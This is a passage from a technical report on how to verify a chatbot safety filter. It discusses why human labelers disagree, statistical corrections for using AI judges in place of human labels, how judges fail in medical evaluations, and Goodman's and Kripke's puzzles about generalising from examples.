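The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it. They are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, when information is missing, and 0.132/0.868, or 0.15, when there is no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of about 2.55. Physicians also disagreed more often on conversations marked as lacking enough context (35.3%) than on those marked as having enough (25.8%).

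Medical uncertainty made no difference. The physicians were judging a response, not choosing a treatment, and they can agree that a response is suitably cautious even if nobody knows which treatment is best.

The comparison does not prove that adding information would remove the disagreement, because conversations that lack information may differ in other ways, including which criteria apply to them. Physicians disagreed most often, in 30% of cases, on the criteria about whether a response should ask for more context. The marks also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it comes from something else.

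### Mistakes, ambiguous policies and different values

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three:

- Labelers misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, so they need better instructions and checks.
- The policy can mean more than one thing, so its authors need to clarify it.
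- Labelers have different values, so someone has to decide how to take them into account.

A majority vote treats all of these alike. Asking labelers for their reasons takes time, and people are often mistaken about why they made a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore try to work out each labeler's rules from the labels alone. Their method, called an annotator policy model, has three steps:

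1. A language model helps compile a list of concepts that matter for safety, such as ammunition or a refusal to answer, and software marks which of them each text contains.
2. For each labeler, a simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of concepts, lead that person to call a text unsafe. It treats a text as safe unless one of its rules applies.
3. The researchers compare the rules of different labelers and read the texts on which the rules differ.

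The first test used five language models as labelers, and any two of them gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the texts, depending on the pair. On data about drugs and weapons, the learned rules predicted 71% to 83% of each model's labels. In another test, one simulated labeler had instructions to treat weapons as safe, and another to treat drugs as safe. The learned rules correctly showed this difference.

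Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Some labelers apparently misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's response. They marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or contradicting the user. The safety experts who provided the reference labels considered this safe, but the policy did not settle the question.

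Some judgments differed between demographic groups. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot spoke kindly about the wonders of nature before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Most millennial labelers considered the chatbot's response unsafe, while older labelers were more likely to accept it.

The method finds patterns that a majority vote would hide, but the researchers classified the causes themselves by reading the rules and examples. They acknowledge that the models do not show why people disagree, and that ambiguity is hard to separate from a difference in values, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. The millennials, for example, may have cared more about misinformation or understood "unsafe" differently. The rules are also approximate, and those that mispredict a sixth or more of a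 labeler's verdicts cannot reliably explain why two labelers disagreed about a particular text.

For the filter, the company could look for rules that several labelers share and ask those labelers about them. If they were judging the likely answer instead of the request, the company can correct the instructions and discard the affected labels. If they read the request correctly but thought the policy covered it, discarding their labels would hide a problem with the policy.

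### Disagreements that disappear on review

Labelers who choose different answers may still accept each other's. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three people labeled each of nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. They decided whether a comment might be toxic and, if so, described its main implication, including whom it was about and whether it concerned their behavior or their situation. Agreement was modest, with kappa ranging from 0.32 to 0.60 for toxicity, depending on the language, and often lower for the details.

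The labelers then reviewed 47 of the English comments, correcting their own mistakes and classifying the remaining differences. Before the review, all three had given the same answer in 34% to 82% of cases, depending on the question. After they corrected their mistakes and counted different answers as agreement when all were correct, they agreed in at least 72% of cases on every question.

One comment wondered whether an earthquake was God's punishment for Turkey's turn away from secularism. One labeler recorded the implication that Muslim Turks had suffered harm, and another recorded the implication that President Erdogan had behaved badly. The comment implies both, but the form had room for only the main implication. Most disagreements that remained after the review came from different interpretations that the labelers considered valid. On each question, at most 9% of cases had a difference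 that they could not explain or accept.

The review covered only comments on which the labelers had already agreed about toxicity, so it does not show how many disagreements would disappear on toxicity itself, the question most like the filter's. The labelers also classified their own disagreements, and people may be generous about a colleague's answer when discussing it together. Still, the earthquake comment shows how a forced choice can create disagreement.

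### People and models divided over the same texts

If people disagreed about how to label texts only because of inattention, there would be little reason to expect language models to disagree about the same texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers and 13 language models independently labeled the texts by written rules, for example for whether a text was about gun control.

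On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement of 0.47 to 0.64 with a person. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was 0.29 to 0.44. These models were hard to tell from another human coder by agreement alone.

Models also disagreed more on the texts that divided people. In the seven tasks with higher agreement, two randomly drawn models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the researchers were unanimous, and 25% of the time on texts where the researchers were split. The results for the other seven tasks were similar. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 online workers, who also disagreed more on the texts that split the researchers, but agreed less with the researchers than most models did.

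This makes carelessness alone an unlikely explanation, since a person's tiredness would not affect a model. But the texts may still have right answers. A text can be difficult for everyone, and models that learned from human writing may share human misunderstandings.

Clearer rules raised agreement in one case. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a task and labeled the same texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came to agree with them almost as well. But the researchers wrote the new rules themselves after working with these texts, so other people might gain less from them. Higher agreement also does not prove that the new rules capture the intended concept.

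When some texts remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. They calculate the result twice, with all the ambiguous texts first in one category and then in the other. For the filter, this means accepting the unanimous labels and leaving the 150 split requests open. The filter is wrong about 15 of the unanimous requests, so its error rate is 1.5% if it is right about all the split requests and 16.5% if it is wrong about all of them. The majority vote gives a single figure of 5.5%, which doesn't show this range.

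### The same votes under different explanations

People interpret disagreement among labelers in three ways. It may be noise around a right answer that better labeling would reveal. It may reflect a limit on measurement, where a right answer exists but labelers cannot determine it from what they see. Or there may be no right answer.

Treating disagreement as noise makes it possible to calculate accuracy without knowing any right answers. *TripScore* (2025), which evaluates travel plans written by AI models, assumes that each human labeler is right equally often and makes mistakes at random. Under these assumptions, with three possible answers and 71.7% agreement between people, each person would be right 83.9% of the time. A model that agreed with people 60.3% of the time would be right 68.9% of the time.

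By the same method, each of the filter's labelers is right about 94.7% of the time and the filter about 97.1%, so the filter would seem better than the people who judge it. But these assumptions also predict how the votes should divide, and they don't fit the company's sample:

| Labelers who mark the request harmful | Requests in the sample | Requests expected if mistakes are equally likely everywhere |
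|---|---:|---:|
| All three | 25 | 45 |
| Two | 75 | 15 |
| One | 75 | 135 |
| None | 825 | 805 |

A different assumption fits the sample exactly. Suppose every labeler always marks 800 of the requests harmless and has a 50% chance of marking each of the other 200 harmful. On average, all three would mark 25 of those 200 harmful, two would mark 75, one would mark 75, and none would mark 25.

The 50% can mean two things. All 200 requests may be harmful, with each labeler overlooking the danger half the time. The filter blocks only 135 requests in total, so it would then miss at least 65 of the 200, or about a third, instead of the 10% implied by the majority vote. Alternatively, people may be evenly divided about these requests, with neither side wrong. In that case, the filter makes no errors on them and at most 15 in the whole sample.

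Both stories are too simple, because the filter blocked all 25 requests with three votes but only 30 of the 75 with one. The requests must differ in some way that affects both the filter and the labelers. But even in more realistic versions, the share of labelers who mark a request as harmful could reflect either how many people hold that view or how likely a person is to notice a real danger. More votes would measure this share more precisely but wouldn't show which of the two it reflects.

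### Repeated labels, added context and discussion

Other kinds of evidence can separate the explanations, because each predicts something different:

| Explanation | If the same people label again | If labelers get missing context | If labelers discuss the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Answers often change | Little changes | People notice mistakes and agree |
| Missing information | Answers mostly stay the same | Agreement rises | Agreement rises if someone has the information |
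| No shared right answer | Answers stay the same | Disagreement remains | People understand each other but still disagree |

The simplest way to tell random oversights from lasting differences of opinion is to have the same people label the requests again. Suppose each labeler judges all 1,000 requests a second time after a few weeks. If labelers overlook the danger in the 200 requests at random on each reading, each would repeat about 90% of their own answers, which is no higher than the agreement between two different labelers. If they hold lasting views, each would repeat nearly all of their answers. Borgohain and Mariathas consider this test the most important next step for HealthBench. They cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases with atypia, a borderline abnormality. If physicians judging chatbots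 were that inconsistent, much of the unexplained disagreement would not come from differences of opinion.

The company can test whether consistent answers are also informed by giving a randomly chosen half of the labelers the relevant part of the policy or an explanation of an unfamiliar slang term. If the labelers in that half agree with each other more than the rest do, the missing information caused some of the disagreement.

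Context about the user needs more care, because with it labelers may judge a different request from the one the filter received. If they learn that someone who asked how to pick a lock is locked out of his own home, they may all call the request harmless. Their agreement would show that the filter lacks information it needs, which the company could have the chatbot ask the user for, but not that blocking the original request was a mistake.

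Discussion can reveal oversights, as it did for the retina specialists who had missed small signs of disease. But people also agree because they defer to a senior colleague or want to finish. The company can check for this by having everyone vote in private and then having two groups discuss the 150 split requests separately. If the groups settled each request at random, they would match on about 75. If they match on 140, something in the requests or the policy probably leads them to the same answers, although both groups could share a misunderstanding. Where the groups disagree and neither can point to something the other overlooked, the company has little basis for counting either verdict as an error.

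## Whether AI judges can replace human labels in a verification claim

In recent tests of medical AI, expert assessment cost $5 to $10 per answer, according to *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. At that price, assessing 100,000 answers would cost at least $500,000, so many large evaluations use a model judge instead. For the filter, the judge would read each request and the filter's verdict, then flag the verdicts it rates as wrong. The company wants to limit how often people would disagree with the filter, but an acceptance test on those flags only limits how often the judge does.

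### Translating the limit into the judge's terms

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct an acceptance test for the judge's mistakes:

1. People label a small random sample of the system's outputs as good or bad.
2. The judge labels the same outputs. This gives estimates of its true-positive rate t, the share of bad outputs it flags (1 minus its miss rate), and its false-alarm rate f.
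3. The company translates its limit on failures into a limit on flags. If the system fails on a share p of cases, the judge flags t × p + f × (1 − p) of them, which equals f + (t − f) × p. A limit of α on failures therefore becomes L = f + (t − f) × α.
4. The company subtracts a margin for chance errors, both in the estimates of t and f and in the next step.
5. The judge labels a much larger sample. The system passes if the share of flags is below the resulting mark.

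To keep the risk of accepting a bad system at about 5%, the margin is 1.645 standard errors:

passing mark = L − 1.645 × √( L(1 − L)/N + α² × t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ )

N is the number of cases that only the judge labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people have labeled.

Suppose the company wants to show that the filter fails on less than 1% of requests. Its judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. The judge labels 100,000 cases, and people have labeled 1,000 good outputs and 100 bad ones:

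L = 0.02 + (0.90 − 0.02) × 0.01 = 2.88%

passing mark = 2.88% − 1.645 × 0.442% ≈ 2.15%

The judge would flag about 2.0% of a flawless filter's verdicts, so even a flawless filter would barely pass. Chance errors in the estimates could also make it fail. If the judge happened to flag 15 of the 1,000 good outputs instead of the expected 20, the pass mark would drop to 1.75%, and the flawless filter would almost certainly fail. Allowing for such errors, it would pass about 63% of the time.

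Nearly all of the margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Having the judge label a million cases would raise the mark only from 2.15% to 2.16%, but labeling more good outputs by hand makes a large difference:

| Good outputs labeled by people | Passing mark | Chance that a flawless filter passes | Chance that a filter with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2.15% | 63% | 26% |
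| 3,000 | 2.45% | 96% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 2.63% | over 99% | 90% |
| Judge's error rates known exactly | 2.79% | over 99% | over 99% |

Feng and colleagues call the distance from the last row the "oracle gap". They prove that a test using estimated error rates always rejects more good systems than one using known rates.

In this example, the company would do better without the judge. A flawless filter always passes the plan with 299 human labels. A filter that fails on 0.5% of requests has a 90% chance of passing with 2,550 human labels, while the test with the judge needs about 10,000 for the same chance. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge helps, and this judge raises too many false alarms to meet it. Of 1,000 verdicts by the filter that fails on 0.5% of requests, about 5 are wrong, but the judge wrongly flags about 20 correct ones. Under the condition, a judge that catches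 90% of failures would help here only if its false-alarm rate were below about 0.2%.

Judges are more useful when failures are common. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with a failure-rate limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, accurate judges clearly improved the test. The researchers also tried the test on real data, with small Qwen and Llama models that classify toxic comments and an older chatbot, Alpaca-7B, whose answers two Llama models judged for safety. The risk of accepting a bad system stayed at about 5%. The test accepted more good systems than one based on the human labels alone when the judge was good, but often fewer when the judge was poor. It never did as well as a test that used the judge's exact error rates.

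The guarantee requires the judge to have the same error rates on both samples, which is hard to ensure when failures are rare. If the filter fails on 1% of requests, the company would need about 10,000 random cases to find 100 failures, so it may collect failures from earlier versions instead. But newer versions may make subtler mistakes. Suppose the company uses the 2.63% mark, and the judge catches only 40% of the new version's failures. If the filter fails on 1.5% of requests, the judge would flag about 2.57% of its verdicts, and the filter would pass more often than not. Feng and colleagues also warn that their formula treats the human labels as correct and relies on an approximation that becomes less precise when failures are rare.

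### Prediction-powered inference and the limit of one half

This test uses the human labels only to measure the judge, although they also show directly how often the filter fails. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them for both purposes. It starts from the judge's flag rate on a large sample and corrects it with a small random sample that both people and the judge have labeled:

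estimated failure rate = flag rate in the large sample + (failure rate − flag rate) in the small sample

For example, the judge flags 2.9% of 100,000 verdicts. In a separate random sample of 1,000, it flags 30 verdicts and people find 10 failures. The judge's flag rate is therefore about 2 percentage points too high, and subtracting this gives a corrected failure rate of 0.9%.

If the judge is poor, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. A later version therefore takes a weighted average of the two estimates, giving the judge more weight the more closely its labels follow people's. With the best weight, the average is never less precise than the estimate from human labels alone. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, methods of this kind usually did better than the researchers' own test, but they defend their test as a way to see what is wrong with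 a judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on all such corrections. If the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no correction can save more than half of the human labels, however many cases the judge labels. The theorem has these conditions:

- Each output either passes or fails, and people label a random sample.
- The correction is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average for every system.
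- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the system is right.

The largest share of human labels that an AI judge can replace is the square of the correlation between its labels and people's. Dorner and colleagues show that this share is at most one half under these conditions.

Suppose the filter is wrong about 50 of 1,000 requests, and the judge is wrong about 50 of the filter's verdicts. At best, the judge flags all 50 failures along with 50 good verdicts. The company then knows that the failures are among the 100 flagged verdicts, but only human labels can show that half of those are real failures. The judge's flags remove about 47% of the variance in the estimate, so they save about 47% of the labels. At worst, the judge misses all 50 failures and flags nothing. It would still agree with people 95% of the time but save no labels.

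In the example with the 1% limit, the filter is right 99% of the time and the judge grades the filter's verdicts correctly about 97.9% of the time, so the theorem applies. Even the best unbiased correction would save only about 27% of the human labels.

Dorner and colleagues measured how much AI judges could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers. The reduction was usually well below half on MMLU and sometimes approached half on MT-Bench. It exceeded half only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The reduction was somewhat larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

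A stronger judge can save more human labels. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the number of labels needed can shrink by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes as the filter could save up to 90% of the labels. The filter has to be fast and cheap because it runs on every request, while the company can afford a much larger and slower model as the judge for a test. But a company that tests its best model has no stronger judge, unless checking an answer is easier than producing it, which it isn't for the filter.

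The company could also allow the correction to be biased. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to estimate a range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when error rates were also estimated separately for cases where the judge was more or less confident. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. But if a range does not contain the true error rate, the estimate is biased, so a company can't use it for a guarantee without further work.

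Without correction, even an accurate judge can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge model classifies 90% of requests correctly, and the company counts every difference from its answers as an error. A perfect filter would score 90%. A worse filter that repeats half of the judge's mistakes and makes no others would be right 95% of the time but would also score 95%. Dorner and colleagues prove that on a task with two possible answers, if every system in the comparison is right wherever the judge is right, the resulting ranking is the exact reverse of the true one.

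### Bias that more verdicts cannot reveal

All of these corrections require human labels, because a judge's own verdicts do not show how often it is wrong. For example, a judge could flag 2.88% of the filter's verdicts either because the filter fails on 1% of requests and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 2%, or because the filter fails on 3.2% of requests and the judge never raises a false alarm.

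Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for judges that choose the better of two answers. Such judges often prefer elaborate answers, and researchers try to estimate this preference and subtract it. In the usual model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are

(q_A − q_B) + c × (x_A − x_B) + k

where q is an answer's quality, x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the judge's preference for elaborate answers, and k is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Now raise the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lower c by the same amount. All the predictions stay the same, so no number of comparisons can determine whether elaborate answers are better or the judge just likes them more. Across 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the data contained no information about this,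 even with 26 times as many comparisons. The preference for the first answer is different, because showing the same two answers in both orders reveals it.

Software that reports a "debiased" score therefore relies on an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than plain ones. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helped on LLMBar, which contains many attractive but worse answers. It hurt on two other datasets, where length and quality were more closely related.

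Xu and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to get trusted labels for at least ten items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. In 6,000 trial decisions, this check never wrongly recommended the correction, though they say only that the true error rate is at most 6%. The second is to write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and have the judge compare both with other answers. Since the quality is the same, a difference in the results shows the bias. This is close to metamorphic testing, and like it, can detect only a bias that somebody has thought of.

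GPT-4o mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content. Correcting for such a preference raised the share of the best answers that five inexpensive judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points, but it made no difference for the most capable of the 15 judges.

### Judges in medicine

Medical researchers have often compared AI judges with experts, so medicine is a good place to see how the judges fail. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes Gershon and colleagues' evaluation of AI advice for pediatricians. The AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when instructed to give a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

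Suppose an AI judge catches 5% of failures and flags 2% of good answers. Feng and colleagues' correction would keep a company from trusting this judge, but it would not make the judge useful. If the limit on failures is 1%, the judge would flag 2.03% of outputs from a system exactly at the limit and 2.00% from a flawless one. Measuring such a small difference would take a very large number of human labels.

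An AI judge can agree with human labels in most cases and still miss every unsafe one. If clinicians label five of 100 medical notes unsafe, a judge that misses all five and wrongly flags five others still agrees with the clinicians on 90.

Judges also have trouble noticing what is missing. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of AI-written notes on patient visits. Judges of eight designs detected added or altered facts well, but could hardly tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Telling them to check for completeness did not solve the problem, though making them search the note for each fact from the conversation helped somewhat. Omissions can be serious, for instance when a note leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns.

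The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The choice of judge can also change how large an improvement appears. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another family of models.

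A company can't assume that AI judges are always too lenient or always too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges accepted more of a set of 50 answers than the stricter of two clinicians did, by 14 to 32 percentage points. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that talk to patients, the judges' safety scores were almost a full point lower than clinicians' on average.

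Adding judges has not helped much either. In the pediatric evaluation, panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge, and the judges agreed more with one another than with physicians. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, the best of five judges matched clinicians on only four of eleven criteria, and panels added one more criterion.

### Judges on contested cases

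A judge's accuracy also depends on how much people agree about a case. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, introduce UPHELD, a dataset of everyday conversations by professional writers, for example about choosing a phone or following a recipe. Models proposed the next turn, and five people compared each proposal with what the writer had written. Agreement was modest, with an average kappa of 0.33, and all five gave the same rating in only about a quarter of cases. These are the results for a judge that answered yes or no:

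| People who gave the most common rating | How often the judge matched it |
|---|---:|
| Two of five | 75.5% |
| Three or four of five | 80% |
| All five | 93% |

A rating that only two of five people gave is an unreliable standard, so the lower figures do not necessarily mean that the judge was worse on contested cases.

In either case, a company that measures its judge only on clear requests will probably overestimate it. Of the original filter's 55 errors, as determined by majority vote, 40 are on requests where the labelers disagreed. If the judge catches 90% of the errors on unanimous requests but only 50% of the others, it catches about 61% overall. A passing mark based on 90% would be too high, and the risk of accepting a bad filter would exceed the promised 5%.

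### The case for model judges

Supporters of model judges point out that human labelers are also an imperfect standard. A judge can agree with experts about as well as they agree with one another, as on HealthBench. In *PatientAgentBench*, when rating how urgently a patient needed care, judges scored within one point of clinicians 84% of the time, while two clinicians scored within one point of each other 70% of the time. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges about surgery, with a kappa of 0.85. Judges do even better on narrow questions, such as whether a model repeated a clinician's suggestion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 had at least 95% precision and 96% recall on several such tasks, meaning that few of its findings were wrong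 and it missed few.

These are good reasons to let a model replace one labeler. Many companies don't use expert labelers, and Dorner and colleagues note that their theorem applies equally to crowd workers who are less accurate than the system they judge. If a model makes fewer mistakes than a crowd worker, replacing the worker improves the labels. But a verification claim also depends on which mistakes the judge makes, and agreement with people may not show this, as in the pediatric evaluation.

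Reports of agreement are also hard to compare. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers had used SummEval, the dataset of news summaries, to check judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and rated the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5. Later papers gave judges other definitions of fluency, used scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or showed them one summary at a time. Agreement between a judge and human raters is hard to interpret when they answered different questions.

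Supporters also value consistency. A judge with fixed instructions can apply the same standard to the first request and the hundred-thousandth without tiring. This helps even if the judge is biased, because the company can measure a stable bias once and correct for it. The correction stops working when the provider updates the judge's model, or when the company changes the filter in a way that alters the filter's mistakes. A judge may also favor outputs from its own family of models.

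Finally, judges keep improving. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the best ones no longer have a well-known bias, and a better judge saves more human labels. But the systems they judge improve too, and Dorner and colleagues' limit depends on the difference between the judge and the system. Better judges therefore help most with systems that stay small and cheap to run, like the filter.

### What would settle it for a particular use

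The company can test whether a judge is good enough for its purpose, but it first has to fix the model version, the instructions and the way of combining verdicts, since a judge with new instructions is in effect a different judge. If it tries several judges, it should choose between them on data separate from the labeled sample, because the judge that does best on that sample will look better than it is. How labelers respond to a forced choice can also affect which judge looks best.

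People then label a random sample of the filter's verdicts without seeing the judge's. This sample shows the false-alarm rate but will contain few failures, so the company needs more failures to estimate how many the judge catches. It must not take them from the cases the judge has flagged, because the judge would then appear to catch everything. It would do better to draw requests from risky topics. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* drew a set of 72 responses in a similar way, after two sets chosen partly by the judge's labels contained too few that physicians considered unsafe. The 72 came from situations likely to produce unsafe answers, such as cases with a missing test result, regardless of what any judge had said about them. If the judge catches all of 29 independent failures, the company can be 95% confident that the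 judge catches more than 90% of failures like these.

With these rates, the company can calculate whether the judge would save any human labels. For a limit of 1%, it often won't, and the company should base the claim on a random sample labeled by people. The company can still use the judge to find failures to fix, or to notice when the filter suddenly gets worse. If the judge passes 97,000 of 100,000 verdicts, people should check a random sample of the ones it passed. Even if they check 299 and find no failures, the judge could still have missed about 970.

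The company needs new human labels if it has used the judge to improve the filter. Keeping the version that the judge flags least can favor mistakes the judge misses, as can training a model on a judge's scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version they are evaluating or how the judge scored it.

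## Whether passing known examples says anything about other cases

Suppose the filter agrees with the labelers on all 1,000 requests in the sample. This does not logically imply anything about the next request. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign verdicts to 20 further requests, and each is compatible with the verdicts on the first 1,000. For any rule that fits the examples, someone can write another that fits them equally well but gives different verdicts on other requests.

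Random sampling avoids this problem within one population, because the company could have drawn any request in it, whatever rule the filter follows. But the company also cares about requests it could not have drawn, such as ones that users will send next year or in a language the chatbot doesn't support yet. Two philosophical arguments explain why it is difficult to draw conclusions about these requests from the sample. Nelson Goodman's is about predicting new cases from old ones, and Saul Kripke's is about what the old cases meant.

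### Green and grue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents the argument with a gemologist who has found that every emerald examined before a certain time *t* is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. The emeralds examined before *t* are therefore grue as well as green. They fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after *t*.

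Whether "grue" or "green" is the word that mentions a time depends on which language one starts with. This was Goodman's answer to the objection that "grue" mentions a time and "green" does not. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of "grue", so that it means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise.

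Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more predictions. If two hypotheses have the same record, his rule favors the one with the better entrenched word. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this does not solve the problem. Even if entrenchment correctly describes how people choose their words, it does not guarantee that predictions made with those words will come true. It also offers little reassurance about a machine that may have learned a different rule.

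Some real sets of examples fit an unwanted rule as well as the intended one. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports that in one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong answers are common misconceptions, the correct answer came first in all 817 questions. "Choose the true answer" and "choose the first answer" therefore both fit every example. After Shen shuffled the answers, choosing the first one was right only 24.8% of the time.

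### What the examples meant

Kripke's argument comes from his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it, someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that she has always used "plus" for a different function, *quaddition*, which gives the ordinary sum for smaller numbers and 5 for everything else. If so, she should answer 5 to stay consistent with her past use of the word.

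Kripke's skeptic grants that her memory and her arithmetic are perfect, and asks what fact about her shows that she meant addition. Her past answers fit both functions. She may have learned a general instruction for adding, but the skeptic can reinterpret the words of that instruction in the same way. She may be disposed to answer 125, but her dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are too large for her to add. A disposition also describes what she would say, while a meaning is supposed to determine what she ought to say. The skeptic considers several more candidates and concludes that there is no such fact.

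According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke reads Wittgenstein as accepting this conclusion but denying that people need such a fact. Members of a community can justifiably say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, but they lose that justification if she starts giving bizarre answers. Someone who had always lived alone could not tell being right from merely feeling sure.

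The philosopher Simon Blackburn objects that a community's responses are also finite, so they fit both addition and some variant of quaddition. And if whatever seems right to an isolated person counts as right, the same is true of a community. He thinks one person's regular practice could be enough.

Kripke compared his problem with Goodman's. As *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"* (1993) recounts, Goodman asks why we should not predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will stay grue. Kripke's skeptic asks how anyone knows that "green" did not mean grue all along, in which case the word now applies to the sky.

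Both problems arise for the filter when users send a new kind of request, such as one for a message in the voice of a dead parent. The company can run the filter to see how it handles these requests. But if none of the 1,000 labeled requests is similar, the results won't show which verdict is right.

The reply from shared practice suggests a test in which labelers who cannot consult one another judge the new requests. If they agree, the company has about as good a reason as people ever have for saying that "harmful" does or does not cover these requests. If informed labelers remain divided, the old labels did not settle whether the word covers them.

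### Equal scores and different behavior

Machine learning has a version of Goodman's problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were not used in training. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets random choices such as the network's starting values. All 50 scored about 75.9% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, typically differing by about a tenth of a percentage point. Their scores varied far more on stress tests with other kinds of images. Models that check retina photos for disease also diverged on photos from an unfamiliar type of camera.

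The same thing could easily happen with two filters. Suppose 1% of requests are in Swahili. Filter A is always right, while filter B is wrong about half of the Swahili requests and right about everything else. B's failure rate is only 0.5%, so there is a 22% chance that both filters get through the 299-case acceptance test without a failure. If the chatbot then becomes popular in Kenya and Swahili grows to 20% of requests, B's failure rate rises to 10%, while A's stays at zero.

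More recent work on language models is partly reassuring. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. This last phase was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones, which is a bad sign for a filter that has to understand new slang.

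*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability, and compared the results across three seeds. It covered 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and an experimental configuration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed averaged 0.061, and half of the gaps were 0.020 or less. But in a tenth of the combinations, the gap was at least 0.16. Most results therefore didn't depend much on the seed, but someone who looks only at the average can miss the few that did.

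Models can also reach the same behavior in different ways. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how small language models learn to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. Models with different seeds improved along very similar paths, but the parts of the network that mattered most were in different layers. Matching scores are therefore not enough to infer the mechanism. This does not show that the models would disagree on new sentences, because different mechanisms may still give the same answers everywhere.

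### Why the area around an example is a poor specification

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network is robust in a small region around each labeled example. If the regions were large enough, they might cover new cases too.

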